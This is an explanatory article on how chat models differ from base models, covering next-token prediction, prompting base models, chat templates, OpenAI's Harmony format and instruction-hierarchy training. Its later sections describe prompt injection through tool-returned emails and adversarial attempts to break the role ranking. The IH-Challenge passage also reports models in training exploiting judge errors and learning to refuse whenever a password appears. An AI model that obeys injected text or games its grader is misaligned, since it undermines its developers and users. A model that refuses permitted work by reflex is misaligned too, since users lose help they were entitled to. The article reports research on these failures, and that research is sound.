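# Chat models built on large language models: how they differ from base models and why alignment research studies them

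## What a base language model does with a question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Developers build the chat models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. In pretraining, which was by far the larger phase for early chat models, they adjust the network until it predicts a huge collection of documents well. This produces a base model, which continues text. In post-training, they turn the base model into a chat model by adjusting the same network further, until it replies as one participant in a conversation, usually as an assistant to a user. Most people have only used chat models, so a base model's response to an ordinary question can look to them like a fault, even though it follows directly from how the model works.

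### Predicting the next token

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate prediction with the string "so long and thanks for". A language model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 of being the next word, and "of" or "wasn't" a probability close to zero. The text the model uses to make its prediction is called its context, which in current models can run to hundreds of thousands of words.

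The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits all text into tokens before the network processes it. Most common English words are one token each, while text in other languages tends to break into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

From next-token probabilities follows the probability of a whole text. If w₁, w₂, …, wₙ are its tokens, and the vertical bar stands for "given", then

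P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. The network estimates each factor. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, once "all" is in the context, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

Pretraining brings these estimates closer to real text. At each point in the collection, the training program changes the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Good prediction requires a fair amount of factual knowledge and reasoning, although the training objective mentions neither. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah,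 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the method of long multiplication. Models learn undesirable patterns in the same way. If "the professor said that" mostly precedes "he" in the training text, the model will tend to reproduce the association.

To generate text from a base model, software draws one token at random according to the probabilities the model predicts, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws an end-of-sequence token, which marked the ends of documents during training, or until the context is full.

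### A question as the start of a document

Given the context "What is the capital of France?", a base model might well continue "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, uses this example to introduce its subject. The model might also answer "Paris".

Both continuations make sense because several kinds of document could begin with those words. A quiz sheet could, with the answers on another page, and so could a list of frequently asked questions, with each answer directly below. A story or a web forum post could too. The next-token probabilities reflect all of these, weighted by how common each was in the training text and how well it fits the context so far. Jurafsky and Martin point out that answers often follow questions in the training text, which is why a base model can answer at all. A small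 cue, such as the labels "Q:" and "A:", helps a great deal. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", the token "Charles" becomes very likely, and after "Charles", "Darwin" does.

Without a cue, the same question can produce an answer on one run and a quiz on the next, because the software draws tokens at random. The early tokens also tend to determine what follows. Once the question about Germany is in the context, the document contains two quiz questions in a row, which makes a third more likely.

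### The usual failures

Many of the well-known cases come from GPT-3, the base model to which OpenAI began selling access in 2020. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might write more phrases of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, includes several completions in full. One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 returned three more story assignments in French. Another prompt showed a short program and asked what a certain list in it was for, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The researchers picked these prompts to show the contrast with their own model, and they gave GPT-3 no cue that an answer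 should follow. The examples show well what the failures look like but are weak evidence of how often they happen. GPT-3 answered the programming question about half the time.

Users of openly released base models have reported similar problems. One complained in a Hugging Face forum thread on Meta's Llama 3, titled *The model repeats the question/answer multiple times in the output*. Meta's account replied that a base model is "not supposed to answer questions", and that the version with "Instruct" in its name was the same model, tuned to answer them. In *A large amount of irrelevant information is generated*, kennethxian (2023) asked a newly released model what 1+1 equals and got the right answer followed by a lot of unrelated text. The explanation was again that the first releases were base models.

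In the 1+1 case, a base model keeps generating text after "2" because the end of the answer isn't necessarily the end of the document. The model gives the end-of-sequence token a high probability only where documents like the one in its context tend to end, and few web pages end after a single digit. It therefore continues with whatever commonly comes next, such as an explanation, another sum, or the same question again.

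### How often base models answer

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the tendency directly. They gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, then used GPT-4o-mini to classify each output as an attempt at an answer, regardless of quality, or a continuation of the question. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, and the researchers called it a nearly pure base model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time.

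A model trained only on ordinary documents should not do that. Liu and colleagues suspected that Alibaba had included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, because the developers of the mathematical versions had reported using question-and-answer data at that stage. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question and 23.8% when given four worked examples first, even though worked examples normally help a base model. The researchers could not inspect the training text, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

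Qwen is probably not unusual. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a 400-billion-parameter model, states that most "base" releases have some instruction data in them. Arcee therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint trained on 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data. Chat transcripts can also get into the training text without the developer choosing to include them, because the web now contains so many. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) contrasts Pythia, which was trained on text collected before such transcripts were widely available, with the newer OLMo 2, whose training text includes them. For similar reasons, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and does not rule out that Llama and Mistral models were trained on the output of other language models.

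Strictly, a base model is one trained only to predict the next token. All of these models may fit that definition, but they learned to predict different text. A recent base model that answers politely may be continuing the kind of chat transcript that appeared in its pretraining data, so comparing it with its chat version can understate how much behaviour comes from training on conversations.

### What a base model lacks

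A base model has no fixed speaker. Marks and colleagues describe it as something like an author who must model many characters. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the network needs some model of Obama, and to continue a forum thread, it needs some model of each participant's aims and way of writing. The network must also infer from the context who is speaking, and the speaker can change in the next paragraph. It may answer a question about France in the voice of a teacher, a bored teenager or a character in a novel.

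A base model also has no built-in distinction between the user's turn and its own. The prompt and the continuation form one sequence of tokens. The RLHF Book chapter explains that a pretrained model typically has special tokens for the beginning and end of a sequence and for padding, but none that separstate the user's words from the model's. Writing the user's next question is therefore a valid continuation. Chat models use a chat template, which formats a conversation as one token sequence and adds markers to separate the speakers.

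The third lack, which matters most for safety, is that nothing in pretraining favours a true or useful continuation over a likely one. A popular misconception or a joke can be a better prediction than an accurate sentence that few people write. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 wrote that the cannonball would bounce off and that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced a mock-spiritual dialogue about the taste of enlightenment. The dialogue is quite a reasonable continuation of a silly question, but it is useless as advice.

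### Alignment and post-training

Ouyang and colleagues called the language modelling objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Alignment means making a model's behaviour match what its developers and users want. A common shorthand, which Ouyang and colleagues took from Askell and colleagues (2021), is that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. In their wording, a helpful model helps the user solve a task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) still uses the same three words for the aim of post-training.

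The shorthand leaves two problems unsolved. Its aims can conflict, most plainly when a user asks for help with something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they usually complied with such requests. Somebody also has to decide what counts as good behaviour. The researchers wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their paid labellers and themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

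Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into a chat model or an agent that takes actions. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from requests paired with good answers. Preference training often follows, in which the model learns from judgements of which of two or more replies is better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, notes that the "reasoning models" produced by this last kind of training are a less standardised category than base and instruct models.

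The architecture can stay the same during this training. InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same design and, at equal size, the same number of parameters; only the parameter values differ. A chat model also generates text the same way as a base model. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and software draws one and adds it to the context. The training changes the probabilities, so that "Paris" is much more likely after a question about France, and an end token is much more likely after "Paris".

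According to Ouyang and colleagues, the two training runs that turned GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that such training mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had. Developers now also rely on post-training to add new capabilities, so the ratio is a poor guide to current models.

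### Measuring the distance between two models

If post-training leaves the machinery alone and shifts probabilities, it helps to have a measure of how far they have shifted. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where Σ means a sum over all outcomes. In words: draw outcomes from P, and take the average of the logarithm of how many times more probable each is under P than under Q. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

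Take a question with two possible outcomes: the model answers, or it writes something else. Let the base model Q answer half the time, as GPT-3 did on the programming question, and suppose that a chat version P answers 95% of the time. With natural logarithms,

KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.5) ≈ 0.61 − 0.12 ≈ 0.49

Swapping the two models gives about 0.83, so KL divergence depends on their order and is not a distance in the everyday sense. If the base model had answered only once in a thousand attempts, the same chat model's divergence from it would be about 6.4. The divergence needed to make a behaviour dominant increases with how rare that behaviour was in the base model. Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training. Liu and colleagues explain that the model that scores the replies is reliable only on text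 similar to what it learned from, and the penalty discourages the chat model from drifting too far from such text.

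## Getting a conversation from a base model by prompting

A base model can hold a rudimentary conversation without further training if its context looks like one. A developer writes a few exchanges in which a person asks for help and an assistant gives it, then adds the real user's question in the same format, followed by the label that opens the assistant's next turn. The model continues the document, most likely with another helpful turn.

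### Why a transcript is enough

The labels "Q:" and "A:" help because few documents with those labels leave the question unanswered. A transcript narrows the possible continuations further. The model then estimates P(X | C), the probability of a text X given the context C, rather than P(X), the probability of X on its own.

Evidence that a prompt is a transcript of a helpful assistant can build up quickly. Suppose that one in a thousand documents that open with a question is such a transcript, and that a polite, accurate exchange is 20 times as probable in one as in any other document. If each exchange counts as independent evidence, one exchange raises the odds that the document is such a transcript from 1:999 to 20:999, and three raise them to about 8:1. The network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training it to predict text pushes its probabilities in the same direction.

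A base model will continue past its reply and write the user's next turn, so the software running it has to detect a stop sequence, a string that marks the end of the reply, and cut the text there.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried this at Anthropic on models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Two of the researchers wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They wrote it before they had any tests to optimise it for. The stop sequence was "Human:", the label that opened the user's turns.

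For the main test, the researchers wrote about 200 comparisons between a better and a worse reply, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities. They counted a model as choosing the reply a with the higher value of log[P(a | q) / P(a)], where q is the question. Dividing by P(a) helps correct for length, since a long reply has a low probability in any context. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models gained more. Harmlessness scores also rose, although the assistant did not refuse a dangerous request in any of the prompt's 14 conversations.

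The prompt also reduced toxic language, most clearly in the larger models, whereas toxicity rose with model size without it. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers also asked the prompted models to complete each test sentence in a non-toxic way. When the researchers let the models continue past the reply, the models wrote grateful user turns such as "Thanks! This looks great!", which lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt did. To prevent this distortion, the researchers blocked the "Human:" label in this test.

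Askell and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for any loss of ability that comes with better behaviour. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes.

Paid contractors also compared replies from pairs of models about 6,000 times. A prompt with one conversation did nearly as well as the full prompt of 14, winning 44% of comparisons at the second-largest model size and 47% at the largest. The researchers left out models with no prompt because these would rarely have kept to the dialogue format, so the comparisons don't show how much people prefer a prompted model to an unprompted one.

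### An honest-seeming assistant

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompting to produce full alignment. A prompted model imitates the kind of assistant the transcript suggests, and that assistant's abilities may differ from the model's own. Their example was a model that implies it can book a flight. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, not to present "an honest-seeming facade" copied from its training data.

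For example, in their own coding test, the researchers began the assistant's reply with "I've tested this function myself so I know that it's correct" to fit the dialogue format, although the model had tested nothing. The sentence would be ordinary in a transcript between two programmers, and it makes correct code a likelier continuation, which is presumably why they included it. The models also did best on the honesty comparisons but still made up information in open conversation, which the researchers found "a bit ironic".

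The prompt also took up most of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at a time, leaving only about 1,500 for anything else. The prompt's length matters less now than it did in 2021, because current models have much longer contexts and software can store and reuse the computation for a fixed prompt.

### Context distillation

Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to get the effect of the prompt without its length. It trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. Training the model on the text of the prompt has a different effect. For example, a language model given the numbers from 1 to 63 as context predicts 64 next. A model trained on that list instead learns that such lists are common, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, but it does continue the pattern once someone begins counting.

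Context distillation instead minimises this loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the fixed prompt, X is text from a large collection, and p_θ is the model in training, whose parameters are θ. The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the original model with the prompt and those of the new model without it. The researchers carried this out in three steps:

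1. They placed the prompt, followed by "Human:", in front of many samples of text. Half of the samples were ordinary pretraining text. The other half were questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with the label "Assistant:" before the answers.
2. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on these samples and stored the 50 highest log-probabilities at each token position.
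3. They trained models of every size to match the stored predictions without the prompt. All remaining tokens shared a 51st category, so that the probabilities still added up to one.

The smaller models learned from the largest model's predictions rather than their own, so any gains could be partly due to those better predictions and not just the prompt.

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests. Contractors preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the researchers called weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Distillation's advantage over simply training on the prompt shrank considerably when the researchers gave both kinds of model a short prompt of two conversations.

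### Three restyled examples

By 2023, developers usually made chat models with instruction tuning and preference training, and researchers used prompting to test how much that training added. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) described a method that retrieved the examples most relevant to each request from a collection. With about nine of these examples in its context, the 13-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 followed chat-style instructions.

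Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced the search with a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, which they called URIAL. They wrote its examples to demonstrate style, because they had found that a base model and its chat version usually rank the same token first and differ mostly in style. The prompt opens with general rules for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with answers. Each answer responds in a friendly way, gives details, often as a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant declines, sympathises and suggests alternatives.

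The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions, 200 of which were harmful or meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4 scored replies to the other 800 from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored replies to the 200 for safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official instruction-tuned version averaged 4.44. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the scores were 4.74 and 4.67. Only the weakest base model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, did worse than its chat version, with 4.33 against 4.47. The same base model scored 2.90 with a plain question-and-answer template and no examples.

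These results show that a strong base model needs very little to produce single replies that a judge likes. They are less convincing as evidence that tuning is unnecessary. Lin and colleagues modelled the style of their examples on ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were also the judges. Human raters agreed with the judges' preferences 87.8% of the time, which reduces the worry that the judges favoured their own style, but people may like that style too. The researchers also wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

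Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested parts of the prompt separately and together on 200 of the same instructions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 2.12 with the bare question, 3.81 with the rules and formatting, 4.73 with the examples alone, and 4.83 with everything, so examples of the desired behaviour helped more than a description of it. A 7-billion-parameter model with examples also did better than the 70-billion-parameter model without them.

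### Where prompting falls short

Lin and colleagues also reported that URIAL could handle several turns if the developer appended the conversation so far as further examples, but their evidence was a case study. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and uses GPT-4 to score replies from 1 to 10. OpenAI also gave them access to the base version of GPT-4.

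| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL prompting scored higher than tuning on the first turn for only two of the nine models, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn it scored lower for all nine, including by four points for GPT-4. Better tuning probably explains much of the gap for the newer models, because the prompted base models' first-turn scores hardly differ from one another.

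Zhao and colleagues suspected that second-turn scores were low because every example had only one turn. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.71 at best, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding single-turn examples raised the first-turn score until there were somewhere between 10 and 30 of them, but lowered the second-turn score.

As Zhao and colleagues added single-turn examples, models trained on them got better at follow-up questions, while models given the same examples in the prompt fell below the base model with no examples. Because the examples were the same, this is the best evidence that tuning does more than a prompt can. A prompted model seems to copy the form of the examples closely, including that each conversation ends after one reply. In another experiment, the researchers left out the questions and kept only the three answers. Mistral-7B-v0.2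 then scored 6.94 on the first turn, almost the same as the 6.99 it scored with both questions and answers. With answers from unrelated kinds of task, it scored 4.13, well below the 6.52 it scored with no examples.

That last figure is surprisingly high for a bare base model, and it depends on how the software picks tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, which prevents many of the usual failures, such as a random early token turning an answer into a quiz. With more random settings, the bare model's scores fell sharply, while the tuned model's hardly changed. Tuning evidently makes good replies likely enough that even random draws tend to produce them.

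Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in following precise instructions. On a test where a program can check whether a reply follows the instructions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 33.9% with their best prompt, and its chat version scored 45.5%. Even the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 41.5%. The prompted model did better than its chat version at using tools, scoring 57.9 against 41.3 on a sample of 100 tasks, and at recalling facts, scoring about 34% against 29%. The base model without the prompt recalled the most facts, scoring 42%, though the test checked only the first sentence of each reply, ignoring any rambling afterwards.

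### Chatbot text in the training data

The training text of recent base models already contains conversations with chatbots, so the prompt is often not their first exposure to the assistant's role, although these experiments treat it as if it were. This is much less of a problem with OpenAI's davinci-002, because its training data ends in June 2021, according to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

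Chatbot text from the web seems, by itself, to have a fairly weak effect on whether a base model writes as a chatbot. *Who Put the I in AI?* counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in training data. The phrase never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the older collection used for Pythia. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection close to the one used for OLMo 2, and about 2,664 times per billion in the examples used to instruction-tune OLMo 2. The author, Kristina Šekrst, had expected the newer web text to teach the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model to speak as an AI. The base model mentioned chatbots in 29% of its continuations, but at the end of pretraining it wrote as one in only 1.8%. After instruction tuning, the model did so in 31%. About three-quarters of the continuations written as a chatbot during pretraining came from prompts that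 were stories about a chatbot. The test questions were about consciousness and inner life, and a larger model might learn more from the same text.

Developers also add instruction data directly to the training of base models. Many now end pretraining with mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller and more carefully selected collection of text. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes adding instruction data before post-training as "an increasingly common practice", and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports the same trend among mainstream models. In the 100-billion-token mid-training mix reported in *Olmo 3* (2025), 5% of the tokens came from Flan, a large collection of instructions with answers, and 1.1% from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning set. At least another 6% were synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore already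 trained on the kind of text that made the difference in Šekrst's experiment, whereas OLMo 2 learned its assistant's turns from a variant of the same Tülu set only in post-training.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered every mathematics question in tests by Liu and colleagues. According to Alibaba's technical report, cited in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), their pretraining text included question-and-answer pairs written by earlier Qwen chat models. The Qwen2.5 base models could also follow a request to put the final answer in a box. Liu and colleagues tried a short prompt that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant, close to the simplest form of the method in this section. The prompt made the Llama and DeepSeek base models answer more often, but it lowered the average benchmark score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 38.2% to 0.0%. This kind of prompt helps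 a model that has no settled way of answering, but it can badly disrupt one that learned a different format in pretraining.

Newer base models are not always easier to prompt. With URIAL, Llama-3-70B did barely better than Llama-2-70B on the first turn and 1.5 points worse on the second. How readily a base model converses depends more on what its developer put into the training text than on its release date. Comparing Arcee AI's TrueBase with its ordinary base model would not isolate the effect of the instruction data, even though both come from the same training run, because the ordinary model was also trained on seven trillion more tokens and had its learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) lowered at the end.

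## How turns and roles are written as text

Askell and colleagues marked the speakers in their prompt with ordinary words, "Human:" and "Assistant:". When such labels also appear inside a message, for example because a user pastes in an interview, it is hard to tell where a turn ends. Chat templates instead mark where messages begin and end with special tokens, which are extra vocabulary entries that ordinary text does not normally produce.

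### From a list of messages to one sequence

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The RLHF Book chapter describes three traditional roles: user for what the person writes, assistant for the model's replies, and system for the system prompt. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's instructions, which may supply the date, correct an unwanted habit or set a style. The chapter's example is an instruction to give every answer in the style of a pirate.

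The chapter also prints the code of a template derived from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), an early format from OpenAI. Developers of open models usually publish such code with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The code does four things:

1. It writes the model's beginning-of-sequence token.
2. It checks that user and assistant messages alternate, and reports an error if they don't.
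3. For each message, it writes a start marker, the name of the role, a line break, the content, an end marker and another line break.
4. If the application wants a reply, it adds one more start marker, the word "assistant" and a line break, with nothing after them.

Suppose the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The user has asked "What is 2 + 2?", the model has replied "2 + 2 = 4." and the user now asks "What about 9 / 2?" The model receives the beginning-of-sequence token, then the system prompt and the three messages in order. Each of these four is written as the start marker, the role ("system", "user" or "assistant"), a line break, the text, the end marker and another line break. After the last one, the input ends with the start marker, "assistant" and a line break.

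The sequence ends where the Assistant's reply should begin, so the most likely continuation is a reply. The model writes one token by token, then writes the end marker. The software stops generating at that token and waits for the user, which keeps a chat model from continuing to generate text after it has correctly answered 1+1. Developers format training conversations the same way and usually compute the loss only on the Assistant's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than questions.

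The software sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. The model has no other record of earlier turns, so if an application shortens or summarises them, the model receives only the edited version.

Templates differ between model families. According to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, part of an online course, Qwen 2 uses ChatML and gives the system prompt its own role, while Mistral's format puts the system prompt inside the first user instruction. Mistral's format therefore has no marker separating the developer's words from the user's. The course warns that using the wrong template can cause poor performance or unexpected behaviour. It also lists failing to escape special characters as a common mistake. Software has to treat everything a user types as ordinary text, even characters that spell a marker.

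### Channels and tools in Harmony

Reasoning models and agents need more than three roles and one kind of reply. OpenAI (2025) published the Harmony format for its gpt-oss models, which are free for anyone to download and run. Harmony has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt. The system message holds more basic settings, such as the model's identity, the current date and how much reasoning the model should do.

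Each Assistant message also includes the name of a channel. The answer that the user sees goes in "final", the model's reasoning goes in "analysis", and most tool calls go in "commentary". The model sometimes also uses "commentary" to tell the user what it is about to do.

In Harmony, the model receives the first question about 2 + 2 as a start marker, "user", a marker that opens the content, "What is 2 + 2?", an end marker, another start marker and "assistant". (A full prompt would begin with the system and developer messages.) The model then completes the header with a channel marker and "analysis", and writes the content marker, a brief note that this is simple arithmetic, and the end marker. Next, it opens a second assistant message with the channel "final", writes "2 + 2 = 4." and finishes with a return marker, which stops generation.

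Before the next turn, the software deletes the analysis message from this output and replaces the return marker with an ordinary end marker. When the user asks "What about 9 / 2?", the model therefore receives its earlier answer without the reasoning that led to it.

Tool calls work differently. In OpenAI's example, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the developer message has already described a weather function. The conversation continues in this order:

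1. The model writes in the analysis channel that it needs the weather function.
2. It opens a commentary message with the function's name as the recipient, writes the location as structured data, and ends with a call marker, which also stops generation.
3. The software runs the function and adds a tool message saying that it is sunny and 20 degrees. The role label of this message is the function's name.
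4. The software opens another Assistant turn, and the model continues.

This time the software leaves the reasoning in place, because the model is still partway through the task and may need it.

The channel labels matter for safety because OpenAI did not train the analysis channel to the same safety standards as the final one. A few tokens in the header separate the two channels within one output. OpenAI advises developers not to show the analysis channel to users, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the reasoning could reveal the developer's instructions. OpenAI also warns that without the Harmony format the models "will not work correctly".

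### A role is a label in the text

With either format, the network reads the markers, role names and message text as a single sequence of tokens and processes them all with the same parameters. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines the context of an agent as a series of messages, each paired with a privilege level. The application has these pairs, but the model receives only the tokens and must infer each message's privilege level from the markers.

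A model has to learn what the markers for turns and roles mean. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to the base version of Qwen3-1.7B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, and it produced gibberish. They concluded that the chat format is a product of post-training and not a property of the underlying weights, but their evidence is a remark in an appendix about one small model, without any counts. The RLHF Book reports a milder failure in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, which rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers.

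The markers probably cause the gibberish, rather than the task of answering a question, since the slightly older Qwen2.5 base models readily answered questions without a template. The gibberish also makes base models hard to compare with chat models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to give the base model plain prompts and the chat version formatted ones, so the differences they measured could come from the training, the format or both.

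Since authority depends on learned associations, a model can mistake text in one role for text in another. An instruction inside a web page looks much like one from the user, apart from the markers around the page. The content alone also doesn't determine whether text is an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an assistant whose system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. A tool returns an email whose words are only information in one context but a request to share the details in another. A prompt injection occurs when the model wrongly treats such content as an instruction and lets it compete with the system prompt.

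### Training models to rank the roles

Developers try to prevent such mistakes by training models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of which instructions to follow when they conflict. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024 with three levels: system, user and tool. OpenAI later added the developer role between system and user. Harmony's ranking also places the Assistant's own messages above tool messages.

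The ranking reflects who controls each kind of message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes rules set by the model's developer, which nobody lower in the ranking can override. Organisations that build products on the model add their own instructions. Users may get settings for style or personality, but these have the least authority, and users can't inspect or change the developer's rules or the organisations' instructions. The ranking therefore protects a company's commercial choices in the same way as its safety rules.

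Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions in role i, counting down from the system message. For each role in turn,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, a format for structured data, and the developer message requires the word "kiwi". After two steps, the permitted replies are those in valid JSON that contain "kiwi". If the user asks for a plain paragraph, no permitted reply fits, so the model should ignore the request. If the user asks for a reply in French, some permitted replies fit, and the model should choose one of those. Taken literally, the formula discards a role's whole message if any part conflicts with a higher role. Guo and colleagues'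 prose description is more sensible, because it has the model ignore only the conflicting instructions.

Training a model to follow this rule is hard. A model may break a system instruction because it ranked the roles wrongly or because the instruction was difficult. If another model acts as judge, it may misjudge subtle conflicts, and the model in training can learn to exploit those errors. The model in training can also learn an easy shortcut, refusing whenever a password appears.

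Guo and colleagues designed their training tasks around these problems. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction that is easy to follow and a short program that checks whether the reply obeyed it. During training, a second model writes lower-ranked messages that conflict with the instruction and keeps those most likely to make the first model fail. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to give replies that pass the check. Some tasks appear to call for a refusal but count it as a failure, such as one with a password that is not confidential according to the higher-ranked message.

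The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people tried to make the model break the ranking and adapted their attempts to its replies, it followed the ranking 63.8% of the time before training and 88.2% after. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on an evaluation with a safety policy in the system prompt.

The score rose from 84% to 95% in conflicts between the system message and the user, and from 83% to 95% in conflicts between the developer and the user, but stayed at 86% in conflicts between the system and developer messages. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect user preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

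These tests consist of conflicts, many of them hostile, so they are weak evidence of how often a model ignores its system prompt in everyday use. GPT-5-Mini is also a small model from 2025. Still, a rule that holds in about 19 of 20 difficult cases is a strong tendency, though someone who can try many times may get past it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can give a user's request more internal weight than the system prompt, despite training meant to prevent this.

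The small number of roles is another limit. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing methods assign authority by role labels that developers fix during training. An agent may receive text from a trusted company database and from an unknown website, and both arrive as tool messages with the same rank.

### Refusals and the template tokens

The markers also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. A template puts the same few tokens between every request and every reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, suspected that chat models' refusals depend too heavily on information gathered at these tokens. They found this dependence in a range of aligned models and showed that it explains some of the models' vulnerability. Making the safety mechanisms less dependent on the template looked like a promising remedy.

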